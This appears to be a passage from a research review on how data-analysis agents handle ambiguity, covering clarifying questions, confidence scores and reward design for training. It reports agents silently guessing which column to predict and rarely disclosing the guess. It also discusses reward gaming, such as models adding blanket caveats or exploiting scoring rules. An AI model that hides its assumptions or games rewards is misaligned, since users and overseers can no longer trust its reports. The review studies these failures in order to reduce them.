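Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested whether agents recognise when a task is ambiguous. They took 112 fully specified tasks that require building a predictive model, and made an ambiguous version of each. In 51 of the ambiguous versions, it was unclear which column to predict. For example, one original task asked for the number of bicycle rentals, in a column called "count". The ambiguous version renamed this column "val_1", added an invented column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to "predict value".

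Agents worked on the ambiguous version twice, once without an invitation to ask and once with the option of asking a single question. They predicted the wrong column in this share of runs:

| Model | No invitation to ask | One question allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% |

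Without asking a question, the agents did about as well as they would have by flipping a coin, as expected if the columns look equally plausible. The more serious problem is that they rarely disclosed their guess. No model flagged the choice in more than 4% of its final answers, although the agents sometimes acknowledged it in their working notes.

In the other 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues removed the description of how they would score the result, so the agent didn't know, for instance, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. They also tried one prompt that encouraged questions and one that discouraged them. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column and in none of the fully specified versions. But with the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about the missing scoring rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of the tasks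 that lacked it. The encouraging prompt led to many unnecessary questions. In the column tasks, 88% of Haiku's unnecessary questions were about style. No combination of model and prompt worked well for both kinds of ambiguity.

The agents in this experiment asked their questions to another language model that knew the missing fact and always answered truthfully, so real users would probably help less. Stronger agents also now exist.

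*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) found a similar reluctance in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. One test request is for the "average rental price per day" of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2, but dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Each test has three versions of a request. Two specify which calculation to use, and the third leaves the choice open.

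Across 204 such tests, the four models mentioned the open choice in 38–70% of cases. Even when a model could do both calculations, it gave both results only 15–58% of the time. The models almost never raised a choice that the wording had settled, so their main error was failing to mention open ones. In a simple alternative, the system first decides whether the request is open and then calculates each version separately. On these tests and an existing benchmark, this increased the share of open requests that received every version by 29 to 63 percentage points compared with giving a single answer. It also needed fewer turns from the user than a clarifying question. Giving both results works well in a report, but not when an agent has to place a single order.

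### Whether a confidence score can decide

To apply a threshold, an agent needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a score that their own company's system gives to answers from databases. The score combines checks of tables, joins and quoted numbers with a language model's judgement and the agreement among five attempts at the same question. The system shows answers that score at least 0.80, adds a warning to those between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds those below 0.60.

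On BIRD, a standard set of database questions, the score only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer from GPT-5.1 was paired with a wrong one, the right one scored higher 62.4% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The system withheld 35.7% of the right answers and 43.7% of the wrong ones. The score also isn't the probability that an answer is right, since answers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 62.5% of the time.

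Much of the problem came from side remarks. The system's prompt asked the model to enrich its answers with comparisons, and a single unsupported remark could cause the system to withhold a correct figure. Venkat and Anjali therefore wrote a new rule, in which the score is the share of the five attempts that agree with the answer, and other checks can only lower it. They fixed the rule before testing it on another benchmark, Spider:

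| | Shown | Shown with a warning | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, right answers | 459 | 5 | 446 |
| Original score, wrong answers | 30 | 3 | 40 |
| New rule, right answers | 692 | 138 | 80 |
| New rule, wrong answers | 31 | 16 | 26 |

The new rule withholds far fewer right answers, but it still shows 31 of the 73 wrong ones without a warning, and these make up 4.3% of all the answers it shows without a warning. At the costs assumed for the bottle order, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2%, so an agent with this error rate would have to ask about every one of these answers. These rates are approximate because a language model judged which answers were right, and people checked only ten of its judgements.

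Agreement between attempts can't reveal a misreading they all share. Venkat and Anjali describe a query that counts an organisation's chemical sites in one state by searching the location column for the state's name. It returns 2 instead of the correct 213 because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the site's code. Five attempts could all search that column and agree on the wrong count.

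Comparing answers with a different model may help somewhat. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a different result from GPT-5.1, the GPT-5.1 answer was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 92.6% overall. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, though most of the answers it flags would be right.

### Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

Developers can also try to train agents to ask at the right time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reasoning-Table* (2025), an early application of this method to questions about tables, scored the final answer with fixed rules.

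Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a question ends the attempt. If p is now the chance that the agent's answer is right, guessing earns p on average and asking earns 0. Since p can't be negative, asking is never better, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. With +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for asking:

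average reward for answering = p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 80%. In general, with a penalty of c, answering is worthwhile only if p is above c ÷ (1 + c). In the bottle order, a right action saves 20 compared with asking, and a wrong one costs 980 more. The penalty should therefore be 980 ÷ 20 = 49 times the reward, so the threshold is 49 ÷ 50 = 98%. This is the 2% rule stated as the chance of being right.

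These thresholds assume that the scoring program can recognise a wrong answer. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found that the usual reward for database queries has a false-positive rate of 32.8%. It compares only the results, and a wrong query can return the right result by chance. If 32.8% of wrong answers earn +1 instead of −4, the average penalty shrinks:

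average reward for a wrong answer = 0.328 × 1 − 0.672 × 4 = −2.36

threshold = 2.36 ÷ 3.36 ≈ 70%

The model would then learn to answer at 70% confidence, although the developer had intended 80%.

The program may also reject correct answers. Xu and colleagues examined 79 BIRD questions with two valid interpretations, of which the benchmark accepts only one. Accepting both raised the accuracy of four models from 25% to 57%. A model trained on such questions learns to guess which interpretation the benchmark's creators preferred, and gets no reward for pointing out that there are two.

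### A training design with clean twins

No published study seems to train agents directly on mismatches between sources in level of detail, period, unit or definition. The closest is perhaps *Mapping Smarter, Not Harder* (2025), which describes an agent that searches the internet when it can't tell what a column means, such as whether "LocalPort" in a computer log is a source or a destination. But its method leaves the language model itself unchanged. The design below is therefore a proposal, though researchers have tested some of its parts separately.

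Each training task would have two versions. In one version of the bottle order, the supplier's manual states that quantities are in cases of 12 per month. In the version without a mismatch, the manual states that they are in bottles per week, and ordering 160 bottles is correct. The request and the tables are identical, so the agent has to open the manual to tell the versions apart. A third version could omit the manual, in which case the agent should ask the supplier.

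The reward would give separate credit for finding the mismatch and for the action:

| | Mismatched version | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Reports this mismatch, in a caveat or a question | +1 | −1 |
| Ends with the right action | +1 | +1 |
| Ends with the wrong action | −4 | −4 |

Separate credit is useful because an agent can check a value and still adopt the wrong one. With a single reward for the action, an agent that found the mismatch but converted the units wrongly would score the same as one that never looked. Under the proposed rewards, five kinds of behaviour would earn:

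| Behaviour | Mismatched version | Clean twin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| Adds the same caveat to every answer | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Finds the mismatch but handles it wrongly | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Always asks, then acts correctly | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Reports only real mismatches and acts correctly | +2 | +1 | +3 |

Clean twins matter most for discouraging blanket caveats. A keyword search like the one in DiscRun-Bench would accept the sentence "units, periods and definitions may differ between these sources" in almost every mismatched task. Without clean twins, this sentence would raise the reward from −4 to −3 even though the agent had checked nothing, so the model would learn to add it everywhere. With clean twins, the agent loses as much on the clean version as it gains on the mismatched one. Developers could also take the share of mismatched versions in which the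 agent reports a mismatch and subtract the share of clean twins in which it does. An agent that adds the caveat to every answer would score zero.

Models do exploit such gaps. *TableGPT-R1* (2025), which trained models to work with tables, added constraints against behaviour such as "opportunistic plotting". Xu and colleagues guard against similar tricks when they evaluate models. They count a false alarm if a model raises a choice that the request has already settled, and they give no credit for a second result if the model only mentions the choice. Nobody seems to have tested these measures as rewards for training on mismatched sources.

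The design has two weaknesses. Half of the training tasks would contain a mismatch, compared with 5% in the earlier example, so the agent might learn to expect too many. Developers could add more clean tasks and measure false alarms on a realistic mix. The agent might also learn to recognise traces of the editing that created the mismatches. Developers could reduce this risk by editing both versions in the same way. They could also leave one kind of mismatch, such as definitions, out of training and test whether the agent still finds it.

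### Training a model to ask

Researchers have trained models to ask about ambiguous requests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a set of questions about financial tables in which 16% of the questions were ambiguous. In one, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" without giving a year, although the table covers both 2018 and 2019. A language model that knew the user's intention played the user.

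Besides a reward for the final answer, their method, CIGAsk, adds a bonus for the decision to ask:

| | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model doesn't ask | −0.3 | 0 |

If q is the chance that a request is ambiguous, this bonus favours asking if:

0.3q − 0.3 × (1 − q) > −0.3q

This holds if q is above one third. That threshold is far too high for an agent whose wrong actions have serious consequences. To lower it to 2%, the developers would have to cut the penalty for an unnecessary question from 0.3 to about 0.012.

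Another reward measures whether the question was useful. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

usefulness = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the usefulness is log 2, or about 0.69. A vague request for "more context" gets a reply that hardly changes the probability, so its usefulness is close to zero. In the example with the missing year, a prompted model made such a request and then gave the wrong amount, 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right amount, 73,260.

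Results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, show what each reward contributed:

| Rewards | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With usefulness | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With bonus for deciding | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

In this set-up, asking could lead to a right answer, so even the reward for the final answer could reinforce asking. The model rarely learned to ask, probably because it never asked at the start of reinforcement learning, and training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces.

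The model asked about 26.0% of the clear requests, and most requests were clear. In 1,000 requests, it would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so around six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. That could still be worthwhile when errors are serious, but users may start to ignore the questions. The method also requires labels that mark which requests are ambiguous, and Li and colleagues tested it only with simulated users who answered accurately.

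A fixed procedure can sometimes do better than a trained model. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes competing queries, runs them and asks a question only if their results differ. In a test on ambiguous database questions, it reached an F1 score of 0.679 without any special training, compared with 0.618 for IntentRL, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Both systems saw only the structure of the tables. But queries that really differ can still give the same result on current data. Liang and colleagues examined 1,206 pairs of competing queries and found 424 that gave the same result until the researchers swapped two values in a column.

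All these methods deal with ambiguity in what the user wants. The request to keep the shelves full is clear, but the supplier's file is ambiguous. An agent that has learned to ask about unclear requests may not learn to question a column that looks clear.

### Rewarding the steps

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. Process reward models score each step of an attempt. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that existing ones, including some built for mathematics, judged data analysis badly. These models read the agent's code without running it, so they missed silent errors. They also gave low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and correcting it after an error message.

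Their own model, DataPRM, runs code on the data before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct and 0 for one that ruins the analysis. To test it, Qiu and colleagues had a much larger model attempt each question in a benchmark called DABStep 16 times and used different methods to choose an answer:

| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
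| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 40.9% |
| Most common answer | 38.0% |
| Reward model for mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 29.1% |

DataPRM beat simply taking the most common answer by about three percentage points, so the gain is real but modest. For reinforcement learning, they combined the two kinds of reward:

total reward = 0.5 × reward for the final answer + 0.5 × average step score

An attempt with four correct steps and a wrong fifth step that makes the final answer wrong earns a reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A small model trained this way scored 78.7% on one data analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another, outperforming a model trained only on final answers. But the reward formula has no term for asking or stopping, so an agent that ends with a confident wrong answer can still earn a substantial reward.

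DataPRM can also search documents, so it could find the supplier's case size in a manual. Whether it would look depends on its training data. A language model scored the steps in those data and got 86 of 100 right in a manual check. If that model scored a step with a wrong unit as correct, DataPRM would learn to do the same. Running DataPRM while an agent works can be slow, because it normally reruns all the agent's earlier code before it scores a step. *AdaPRA* (2026) had to adapt it because that isn't feasible when the code takes hours.

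Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, use a much cheaper signal that needs neither a trained model nor a correct answer. After each step, software writes the agent's current table as text, in the form "column is value", and compares it with the question:

reward = longest sequence of words shared in the same order ÷ length of the table's text

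The question "supply for product 17" and the table text "supply is 80 product is 17" share "supply", "product" and "17" in that order. The table text has six words, so the reward is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. If the agent keeps an irrelevant column, such as "warehouse is north", the reward falls to 3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.33.

This reward helps agents keep the relevant rows and columns and stop at the right time. Across six models and three benchmarks, it raised accuracy by an average of 26.7 percentage points without any training. In a preliminary experiment, using it for reinforcement learning added another 8.3 points. But it can't detect mismatched units. In the example, the table gets 0.5 whether it contains the raw 80 or the correctly converted 240. Adding the words "bottles per week" to the table would even lower the reward, because they aren't in the question.

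### Training on corrected database questions

A model can learn to repeat the errors in its training data. Zhu, Choi and colleagues had SQL experts check 2,500 training questions from BIRD and found errors in 61% of them. The reference query was wrong in 52% of cases, the question in 26% and the accompanying notes in 18%. Reinforcement learning on the corrected questions led to 11–16% higher accuracy than training on the originals.

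The trained models still tended to ignore the notes that supply background knowledge for a question and to rely on their own assumptions about what terms meant. An agent that ignores a supplier's manual makes the same mistake. Zhu, Choi and colleagues therefore added a reward for using the notes. They also made the scoring stricter, so that fewer wrong queries earned a reward by returning the right result. Without these changes, the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 remained 3–4% below the human score of about 93%, which came from a related but different test. With them, it reached 93.8% on a fully corrected test and 91.4% on a version whose questions and notes still contained errors.

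This is encouraging evidence that training can make a model use documented definitions. It doesn't show that the model would ask for a missing definition, because the experts checked that every training question was answerable and had only one interpretation. A model trained on such questions would be more likely to convert the supplier's 80 correctly if a note gave the unit, but it would have had no practice in asking for the unit when there was no note.
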